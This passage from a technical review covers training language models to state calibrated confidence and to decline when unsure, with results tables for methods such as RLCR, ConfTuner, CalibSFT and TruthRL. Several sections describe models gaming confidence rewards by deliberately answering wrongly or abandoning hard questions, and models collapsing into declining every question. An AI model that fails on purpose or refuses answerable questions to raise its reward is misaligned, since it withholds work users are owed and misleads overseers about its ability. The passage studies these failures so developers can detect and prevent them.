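| | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics AUROC | Mathematics ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
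|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| with log loss classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| RLCR after fine-tuning | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

Here the classifier matches RLCR on calibration and clearly beats it on discrimination. The model's written analyses of its own mathematics were rather generic, so Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 500 better analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This raised the AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell by seven points.

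Much of that loss occurred because the fine-tuned model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote a random number in the answer space, even when the question had nothing to do with mathematics. Adding an instruction not to do this brought accuracy on unfamiliar questions back up to 49.8%.

Since RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, Damani and colleagues tested the two separately on HotpotQA. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its average output from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a developer who needs short responses can skip the analysis and still keep much of the improvement.

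The gains varied with the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for correctness-only training. The improvement was much smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, where RLCR reached 0.23 and correctness-only training 0.36.

RLCR also doesn't make a model's confidences consistent with each other. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. Weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence still gave better accuracy than a plain majority vote.

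### Which rewards a model can't game

Damani and colleagues prove their result for rewards made of a fixed payment for correctness minus a proper scoring rule. Tan and colleagues allow any pair of rewards, f(c) for a right answer given with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. They assume that both change smoothly, and write f′ and g′ for their slopes. A model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose if

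- c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0 at every confidence c
- f never falls as confidence rises, and g never rises
- f(0) ≥ g(0), so that at the lowest confidence a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one

The first two conditions make the reward proper. If a model whose chance of being right is c raises its stated confidence slightly above c, it gains f′(c) with probability c and loses −g′(c) with probability 1 − c. The expected gain and loss have to cancel, or the model would do better by reporting a different confidence.

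The third condition deals with effort. An honest model earns c × f(c) + (1 − c) × g(c) on average, and the slope of this expression is

f(c) − g(c) + [c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c)]

The part in square brackets is 0 by the first condition, which leaves f(c) − g(c). Trying harder therefore raises the expected reward as long as a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at the same confidence. This difference can only grow as confidence rises, so a developer only has to check that it is positive at a confidence of 0.

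RLCR passes this check because f(0) and g(0) are both 0. Doubling the Brier term makes it fail, since f(0) becomes 1 − 2 = −1 while g(0) stays at 0. The doubled Brier score is still bounded and proper, so those two properties are not enough, although the summary in *Beyond Binary Rewards* suggests that they are. The reward for correctness must also be at least as large as the biggest penalty that a right answer can receive.

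No finite reward for correctness can always offset the log loss, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the allowed confidences. The lowest in their experiments was 1/202, where the log loss for a right answer is 5.3. Multiplying the log loss by 1/5.3, or about 0.19, keeps that penalty from exceeding the reward for correctness.

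These conditions rule out gaming but don't guarantee an incentive for honesty. A correctness-only reward satisfies them all, but f is always 1 and g is always 0, so the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states. Honesty is the only best policy if f also always rises and g always falls as stated confidence increases.

### Averaging over confidence thresholds

Tan and colleagues also prove that a reward meets their conditions exactly when it is an average of threshold penalties plus a bonus for correctness. At a confidence threshold of t, as before, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t / (1 − t) points.

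Imagine that a model faces every threshold at once and states a single confidence c. It counts as answering wherever t is below c and as declining elsewhere. If w(t) is the weight on each threshold, its total reward is

f(c) = ∫ from 0 to c of w(t) dt, for a right answer

g(c) = −∫ from 0 to c of w(t) × t / (1 − t) dt, for a wrong answer

Raising c slightly adds one more threshold, so f′(c) is w(c) and g′(c) is −w(c) × c / (1 − c), which satisfy the first two conditions. At c = 0 the model declines at every threshold, so f and g are both 0 and the third condition holds.

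The proof also works in reverse. For any reward that meets the conditions, let the weight on threshold c be f′(c). The first condition then fixes the slope of g, so f and g must equal the two integrals plus constants. Adding the same constant to the reward for every answer, right or wrong, doesn't affect behaviour. Any additional constant for right answers is the bonus, which can't be negative under the third condition.

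This splits each reward into two parts:

| Reward | Weight on threshold t | Bonus for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 1 |
| RLCR | 2(1 − t) | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 4(1 − t) | −1 |
| Brier score alone | 2(1 − t) | −1 |

Used alone, the Brier score equals a sensible average of threshold penalties plus a one-point penalty for being right. RLCR exactly cancels that one-point penalty. A developer who worries about the weak incentive on hard questions could add a further bonus b for being right, which raises an honest model's expected reward to p² + bp without giving it a reason to misstate its confidence.

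Training on a single threshold teaches a model much less. Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which only taught it to judge whether its chance of being right was above 50%. When they later made it answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31.

A developer may want the model to give up when its confidence is low. A simple way to do this is to reward correctness less. If RLCR gave 0.7 for a right answer instead of 1, an honest attempt with probability p of success would score p(p − 0.3) on average. This is negative when p is below 30%, so giving up would score higher. Tan and colleagues instead propose shifting f and g separately, but this can discourage far more attempts than intended. Applied to RLCR with a threshold of 50%, their method gives 0.25 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0%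 confidence, but only 0.16 on average for an honest attempt with a 90% chance of success.

### Where the gaming shows up

Tan and colleagues tested these rewards mainly on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with four sets of questions split by difficulty. The table gives accuracy on their own version of the altered HotpotQA and on the hard questions from two mathematics sets, DeepMath and BigMath.

| | HotpotQA easy | HotpotQA medium | HotpotQA hard | DeepMath hard | BigMath hard |
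|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The HotpotQA results fit the theory well. With the doubled Brier term, the model loses about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, where an honest attempt usually has a negative reward. Late in training, some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The log loss, which makes giving up worthwhile over a wider range, reduces accuracy more. Reducing its weight to 0.19 removes the problem and keeps accuracy within about a point of correctness-only training in every column.

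The mathematics results are harder to explain. With the doubled term, the model gave up on every DeepMath question, even the easy ones, about 53% of which it could have learned to answer correctly. On BigMath it hardly gave up at all, although it got only a third of the hard questions right. The model's ability early in training may matter. If most attempts fail at first, giving up earns more reward on nearly every question, and the model stops trying before its accuracy can improve. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when gaming occurs to future work.

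Damani and colleagues found no sign of gaming when they trained on HotpotQA with log loss, apart from slightly lower accuracy (59.5%). But they reported results on questions with both key paragraphs present, so they could have missed a model that gave up mainly on questions with paragraphs missing.

This selective gaming is easy to overlook because overall accuracy can still rise during training, as the model improves on easy questions while it abandons hard ones. A developer can look for it by comparing the model's accuracy at each level of difficulty with that of a model rewarded only for correctness, as Tan and colleagues did.

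On the hard questions, RLCR was 0.7 to 2.1 points less accurate than correctness-only training in all three columns. This is the expected effect of its weak incentive to try when success is unlikely, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

### Leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence

RLCR penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points exactly as much as understating it by 20 points. Tan and colleagues describe a range of rewards that differ in how they treat these two errors. A correctness-only reward is at one end and penalizes neither. Next come rewards that penalize understatement more, then RLCR, then rewards that penalize overstatement more. The Brier-log hybrid is at the other end. For an answer given with confidence c, it gives a reward of c if the answer is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong.

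For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average cost of each misreport is:

| Reward | Reporting 90% | Reporting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
| Strong lean to overconfidence (Overconfidence-1000) | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Mild lean to overconfidence (Overconfidence-4) | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Lean to underconfidence (Underconfidence-4) | 0.081 | 0.049 |
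| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The difference comes from the weights on the thresholds, since a reward that puts more weight on high thresholds penalizes overstated confidence more heavily. A developer of a medical system might choose such a reward, because most of its users need high confidence before they act. For a brainstorming tool, putting more weight on low thresholds makes sense, because missing an idea is worse than suggesting a bad one.

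All the rewards in the range except correctness-only are strictly proper, so a model that could optimise them perfectly would report 70% under each of them. If the model is unsure of its own chance of success, and the chance is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, the best report is still the average, 70%. Tan and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to suggest that this uncertainty gives the model an incentive to lean. The lean can only appear when training is incomplete or the model can't control its stated confidence precisely. Tan and colleagues expect these rewards to be useful when a model has limited capacity or is difficult to train.

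In their experiments, models tended to become less overconfident along the range. On BigMath, correctness-only left the model the most overconfident, followed by the strong lean to overconfidence, while RLCR and the hybrid produced good calibration. The same trend appeared with Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, except when Qwen3-4B was trained on DeepMath and often failed to follow the required format. Part of the trend may reflect how weak the penalties are at the overconfident end. Overstating confidence by 20 points lowers the reward by only 0.004 there, so training puts little pressure on a model that starts out overconfident to change.

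On DeepMath's easy questions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also got only 33% right with the hybrid, compared with 51% with RLCR. The theory doesn't predict this gap, because neither reward encourages wrong answers. RLCR is therefore the safer default unless the developer has a clear reason to protect users with high thresholds.

### Small models and checkable answers

All the models in these experiments are small, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at estimating their chances of being right, but Damani and colleagues suspect that they are also more likely to learn to increase their reward by failing deliberately.

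The experiments also rely on short answers that a program or another model can mark as right or wrong. A legal memo or a piece of research advice can be partly right, and neither method includes a way to score the confidence attached to it. Tan and colleagues raise a related problem with questions that can't be answered from the information given. The reward works whether a developer treats "not enough information" as the right answer, to be given with 100% confidence, or asks for a best guess with a confidence near 0%, but the two choices train very different models.

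Even for short answers, the model learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer, and the grader can be wrong. The exact matching used for HotpotQA would reject "French" as the nationality of Jacques Sernas, so a model that gave that answer would get a higher reward by reporting low confidence, even if it was sure he was French.

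## Choosing a training method for confidence

RLCR needs a full reinforcement-learning run on questions whose answers a program can check. Many developers have too little data for this, or don't want to risk changing how their model answers. Their choice of method depends mostly on how many labelled cases they have, and on whether the labels give the right answer or only show whether the model's answer was right.

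### A few labelled cases: temperature scaling

With only a few labelled cases, a developer can leave the model alone and correct its probabilities afterwards. The usual way is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2017. A network gives each option i a raw score z_i and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number T:

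p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases held back from training. Changing T keeps the options in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes more flexible versions that multiply the scores by a vector or a matrix. These have more numbers to fit, so they need more data.

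For a single confidence q, the method divides the log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), by T. Model C gives every answer 95%, a log-odds of 2.94. The best T, about 7.3, lowers the log-odds to 0.41 and the confidence to 60%. Model C then matches Model A, but its discrimination is no better than before.

Temperature scaling can also fail to fix calibration. Suppose Model B gave 99% and 80% to its two groups of answers, which are right 90% and 30% of the time. The best T is about 3.2, which gives 81% and 61%. The ECE only falls from about 0.30 to 0.20, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number can't move a confidence across 50%. Adding a constant to the log-odds after the division solves this. With a T of 1.05 and a constant of −2.16, both groups get the right confidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), a design for small models that sort documents for one organisation,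 fits such a constant for yes-or-no questions.

Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the corrections they tried, and often the most effective. But if the model gets every labelled case right, the log loss keeps falling as the temperature, T, approaches 0, and every confidence goes to 100%. Antunes and colleagues therefore put a limit on T. Temperature scaling also can't lower a stated confidence of 100%, because its log-odds are infinite, so the developer has to cap such figures first, at 99% for example.

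### Many labelled cases: scoring every possible confidence

A developer with a couple of thousand labelled cases can train the model to state its confidence more accurately. This is difficult because nobody can observe the real probability that an answer is right, so the model has no correct figure to imitate. Some earlier methods estimated that probability. SaySelf, for example, used the agreement among 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions.

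Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the estimate by using a proper scoring rule. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a whole number from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues read off the probability q_i that the model gives to each of the 101 numbers, and compute

loss = Σ q_i × (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the average Brier score over all the confidences the model might have stated. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is

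p(1 − p) + Σ q_i × (p − i/100)²

which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p.

The table shows results for three open models before and after training on HotpotQA. It gives their results on HotpotQA and their average over four other sets of questions.

| | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
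| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Training took 2,000 examples and four minutes on four graphics processors, compared with two hours for SaySelf. That is very little compute for the improvement in Llama and Ministral. However, Qwen's expected calibration error was still 0.42 on the same kind of questions it had trained on, so a developer should test the trained model on familiar questions as well as new ones.

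The method can also help with a model that the developer can't train. Li and colleagues had their trained Llama rate the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Across the five sets, Llama's ratings had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own ratings, and a slightly higher AUROC (0.63 against 0.59).

### Only the outcome of the chosen answer

Sometimes a developer learns whether the model's choice was right, but not what the right answer was if the choice was wrong. Antunes and colleagues give the example of a public legal office that sends a court document to one of its units. If that was the wrong unit, the office finds out, but doesn't learn which unit was right.

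Suppose the model assigns probability p_a to each option a, and c_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it isn't. A developer who knows the right option can compute the Brier score over all the options and train on it directly. If she doesn't know it, she can let the model pick an option with probability p_a and reward it with c_a − p_a, which depends only on the option it picked.

A basic reinforcement-learning step multiplies this reward by the gradient of ln p_a (the direction that makes option a more likely). Averaged over the options the model might pick, the step is

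Σ p_a × (c_a − p_a) × ∇ ln p_a

= Σ (c_a − p_a) × ∇p_a

= −½ × ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²

The second line follows because p_a × ∇ ln p_a equals ∇p_a, and the third follows from the chain rule. On average, the model takes exactly half the step that would lower the Brier score fastest. The developer has to treat the p_a in the reward as a fixed number and leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that division can cause overconfidence. Removing p_a from the reward would turn it into a correctness-only reward.

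The result is right on average but noisy. Suppose a model gives 70% to the right option and 30% to the only other one. The log-odds of the right option move by 0.09 (times the learning rate) when the model picks it, and by 0.21 when the model picks the other. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.126. Training directly on half the Brier score moves the log-odds by 0.126 every time.

Direct scoring is therefore better whenever the developer knows the right option. Antunes and colleagues use it for their model because they write most of their training documents to fit labels chosen in advance. They train on the sum of the log loss and the Brier score to get the benefits of both.

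Direct scoring also works for stated confidence. The developer only needs to know whether the model's answer was right. She can then calculate the penalty for every confidence the model could have stated, from 0 to 100, as ConfTuner does. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the developer also wants to train text that the model writes before its confidence, such as an analysis of what might be wrong, because there are far too many possible analyses to score them all.

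### Reinforcement learning on confidence alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the confidence a model states in an answer it has already given. The input includes both the question and the answer, so the model can't raise its reward by answering badly on purpose. The method also can't improve the answers, so a developer who wants better answers as well as calibrated confidence has to train for correctness first and then for confidence.

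*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports an AUROC of 0.81 on mathematics for *Rewarding Doubt*, with Qwen3-8B as the starting model. Damani and colleagues got only 0.53 from a similar method. The models, questions and training details all differed, so it is hard to say which caused the gap.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

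Ma and colleagues train the model to answer and to state its confidence in a single run. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence. They reward the text before the marker only for correctness, and the text after it only for how close the stated confidence is to a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's eight answers to the same question that were right.

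This method gave an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.13 with Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems. RLCR had an accuracy of 56.5% and an ECE of 0.14. Correctness-only training gave an accuracy of 60.4%. When the model also had to state its confidence, that training gave an accuracy of 57.4% and an ECE of 0.37. When Ma and colleagues trained their method without separating the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.26.

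They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals. In an overconfident model, right responses tend to have higher confidence, so making them more common also raises average confidence, which was already too high. But the proof holds accuracy fixed while confidence rises. If training shifts 10% of a model's responses to a question from wrong to right, accuracy rises by 10 points and average confidence by at most 10, so the gap between them can't grow. The separation may still help in practice, for instance by keeping a noisy confidence reward from affecting the reasoning.

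The confidence reward is also flawed, because it uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which is not a proper score. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a question and can't tell which of its answers are right. If the target gives equal weight to the answer and the group, it is about 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The average penalty is then 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21 for reporting 70%, but only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for reporting 85%. Squaring the difference would make 70% the best report. Ma and colleagues' ECE is still low, so the flaw may do little harm when a model can tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones, but replacing the reward has no drawback.

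Ma and colleagues also argue that correctness-only training distorts a model so much that a classifier added afterwards can't repair its confidence. But the classifier they tested seems to have been a poor one. It used statistics of the token probabilities and had an AUROC of 0.58, while the plain token probabilities of the same model did better, and Damani and colleagues' much larger classifier worked well on mathematics.

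### Widening the range of confidences first

A weakness of all the reinforcement-learning methods is that a model learns only from the confidences it tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports that when three open models answered mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong.

The training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on some question, but reports 95% confidence in 99 of 100 responses and 30% in the other. Reporting 30% has a much better expected Brier score (0.21 against 0.63), but the training signal towards it is only 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model used the two values equally often, the signal would be 0.11, about 25 times as strong.

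ConfTuner has the same problem, because its loss is the exact average that reinforcement learning estimates by sampling. Computing the average exactly removes the sampling noise, but the gradient for each confidence number still shrinks as the model gives that number less probability. This might be why Qwen improved so little.

Reinforcement learning has trouble raising the probability of confidence levels that the model rarely states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* addresses this with CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can raise these probabilities even when they start low. If the confidence in a training example is 30% and the model assigns that figure a probability of 1%, the log loss pushes the figure's logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.99.

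The developer samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the success rate on the question and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 90% and the wrong ones 40%. The average target is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which matches the success rate. About 61% of the targets are exactly 0% or 100%, because the model answers many questions right every time or wrong every time. The developer therefore draws the same number of responses for each target value. The model then learns the confidences from all the drawn responses, but the reasoning only from the right ones.

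The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions unlike those used in training.

| | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | General accuracy | General AUROC | General ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Correctness-only | 64.2% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
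| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 65.6% | 0.81 | 0.17 | 43.7% | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| CalibSFT, then *Rewarding Doubt* | 67.6% | 0.87 | 0.14 | 45.6% | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Ma and colleagues | 64.7% | 0.78 | 0.12 | 44.0% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| CalibSFT, then Ma and colleagues | 64.8% | 0.85 | 0.10 | 44.8% | 0.73 | 0.17 |

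CalibSFT improves every method on both kinds of question without reducing accuracy. It is less useful alone, because its AUROC on general questions is lower than the starting model's.

The table also weakens the case for separate rewards. In these results, RLCR is slightly more accurate than both correctness-only training and Ma and colleagues' method, and it has the higher AUROC of the two confidence methods. The loss of accuracy that Ma and colleagues saw with RLCR may therefore have come from their set-up. CalibSFT followed by RLCR currently looks like the best-supported option for developers, although an ECE of 0.18 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

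A developer can easily spot a model with too narrow a range of confidence by comparing its accuracy and average confidence on easier and harder problems. After RLCR alone, Qwen3-8B was about 39% less accurate on one hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. The developer can also count how many different confidences the model states over repeated runs of one question.

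### Several answers to one question

A single answer with a single confidence is poorly suited to a question such as which illness a patient has. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to train Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score of the three confidences.

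The table compares this with ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues ran the ordinary model three times to get three answers. The ECE is for the first answer only.

| | Right answers per set of three | First-answer accuracy | First-answer ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis, one answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Medical diagnosis, three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| Altered HotpotQA, one answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
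| Altered HotpotQA, three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming, one answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Programming, three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

The three-answer model found more right answers in every case, and on the medical questions it used fewer than half as many tokens. But its first diagnosis was right less often, so a developer who will show users only one answer should train the model to give only one.

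The failure on HotpotQA came from the model's tendency to make its three confidences add up to 100%. In one medical example, it gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, which left no probability for any other illness. On HotpotQA, fewer than 30% of its sets of three answers contained the right one, so the total should usually have been far below 100%. Training didn't correct this, perhaps because the model rarely produced any other total. A developer can check for this problem by comparing the total confidence with how often any of the answers is right.

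### Long texts

A page of text makes many claims, so no single number describes how likely it is to be right. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't apply, and the usual rewards need a single answer to grade. *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead scores the forecasts that a reader makes about related questions when relying on the text. The text counts as calibrated if those forecasts are calibrated.

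They trained Llama 2 7B in two steps:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs on each topic, and a stronger model merged them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared. Llama then learned to imitate the merged paragraphs.
2. In reinforcement learning, Llama wrote a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question without seeing the question. A second model read the paragraph and gave probabilities to possible answers. Llama's reward was the log of the probability given to the right one.

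The log score depends only on the probability given to the right answer, so a reader could score very well by giving 100% to several answers at once. Band and colleagues therefore added a penalty for when the reader's probabilities didn't add up to 1.

Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were about as accurate. The result also held when the model wrote short biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on. In one biography, it gave 75% confidence to the claim that the engineer Rory Byrne had been a chief designer for Formula 1 teams "like Ferrari and McLaren".

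These results call for some caution because the readers were told to ignore what they already knew, which real readers don't do. Band and colleagues also noticed that their models made more true but vague claims, which raise accuracy without telling the reader much. A developer should therefore count the specific claims in the text before and after training.

Training only on percentages takes fewer resources and might be enough for short replies. Li and colleagues asked their Llama model, trained this way, to express its doubts in ordinary words, and had GPT-4o translate the phrases into numbers. The average ECE was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model and 0.11 when the trained model gave percentages. They leave open whether this works in longer conversations.

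### Forecasts of real events

The Brier score is safe to use on its own for forecasts of real events, because the model can't influence them. These forecasts also need no human labels, since the outcome serves as the label once it is known.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, with the negative of the Brier score as the reward. The developer also has to choose a reward for responses that contain no usable probability. The paper describes a strict version, which gives −1, and a soft version, which gives −0.25. A forecast of 50% always receives −0.25, and an honest forecast never receives less than that on average, so even the soft version gives an honest model no incentive to withhold a forecast.

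In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B to forecast events whose outcomes were already known, showing it only information from before each outcome. Training improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model also outperformed Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters. Such training depends on keeping later information out, because a model that has seen the outcome learns to look it up instead of forecasting.

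*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids that risk by using events that are still undecided when the model makes its forecast. Its agents train each day on the outcomes that have come in. After eight days of training, a test of the daily versions on the same 500 questions showed that accuracy and Brier score had generally improved. Eight days is a short trial, and the method can only use events that are decided quickly.

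The typical failure is a drift towards 0% and 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this happens after enough passes over the same data, and treats it as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. Each event has only one outcome, so a model that sees the event often enough can memorise that outcome. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could add to the drift. The paper suggests stopping training early, and a developer can tell when to stop by tracking the Brier score on events decided after those in the training data.

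## Training a model to decline when it does not know

A model that states its confidence leaves readers to decide whether to rely on its answer. Many developers would rather have the model say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong, so they give declining a separate reward. They have to choose how large that reward is, whether to show the model examples of declining before this training, and whether the confidence threshold for answering is fixed or stated in each prompt.

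### The three-way reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It trains the model with GRPO, which compares each response with the others in its group. If a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know" responses, a reward that only separates right from not right gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under the three-way reward, declining scores above that group's average and becomes more likely. In a group where right answers outnumber wrong ones, declining scores below the average and becomes less likely.

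The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32% | 53% | 15% | 38% |
| Right-or-not reward | 37% | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of declining | 20% | 34% | 47% | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31% | 21% | 49% | 60% |

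The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

### How much credit declining should earn

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns r, an answer with probability p of being right is worth 2p − 1 on average. Answering therefore pays when

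p > (1 + r) / 2

A credit of 0 for declining sets the threshold at 50%. *TIAR* (2026) objects that this treats all questions as equally difficult, and proposes basing the credit on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed. The credit is 1 if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed. This strengthens the incentive to answer very easy questions and decline very hard ones, but the threshold is still 50%.

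In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the credit a model received for declining to answer. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on medical entrance exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". Each cell in the table gives the percentages of questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

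| Credit | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At a credit of −0.5, the threshold equals the success rate of a random guess among four options, so declining never scores better than guessing, and neither model declined. At 0.3, Qwen's answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 71% before training. At 0, training doesn't seem to have helped, because Qwen gave as many wrong answers as before and fewer right ones. The test had only about 100 questions, so any of these percentages could easily be off by several points.

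With a reward of 0.3 for refusing, Granite refused every question and earned 0.30 per question, which was close to the best it could do. The Granite model in the row above, which refused more selectively, would have earned 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.78, or about 0.32, under the same reward.

### When a model declines everything

A model can also learn to decline every question when the reward clearly favours answering some. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the rest. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4.5 and declining earns 0, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above about 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. But the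 model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so the larger losses on hard questions also make it stop answering easy ones. Its average reward rises from about −1.5 to 0, which looks like progress, although answering only the easy questions would earn 0.225.

The model then has trouble recovering. Let a be its probability of answering, v the log-odds of a, and v₀ the log-odds before training. In the simplest case, with a separate v for each question, v changes at a rate proportional to

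a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here m is the expected score for answering. The term with β comes from a penalty that developers commonly add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001, so the pull back towards the original model weakens along with the reward signal. If each question had a separate v, the model would still end up close to the right decisions for small β, so the collapse requires questions to share part of v.

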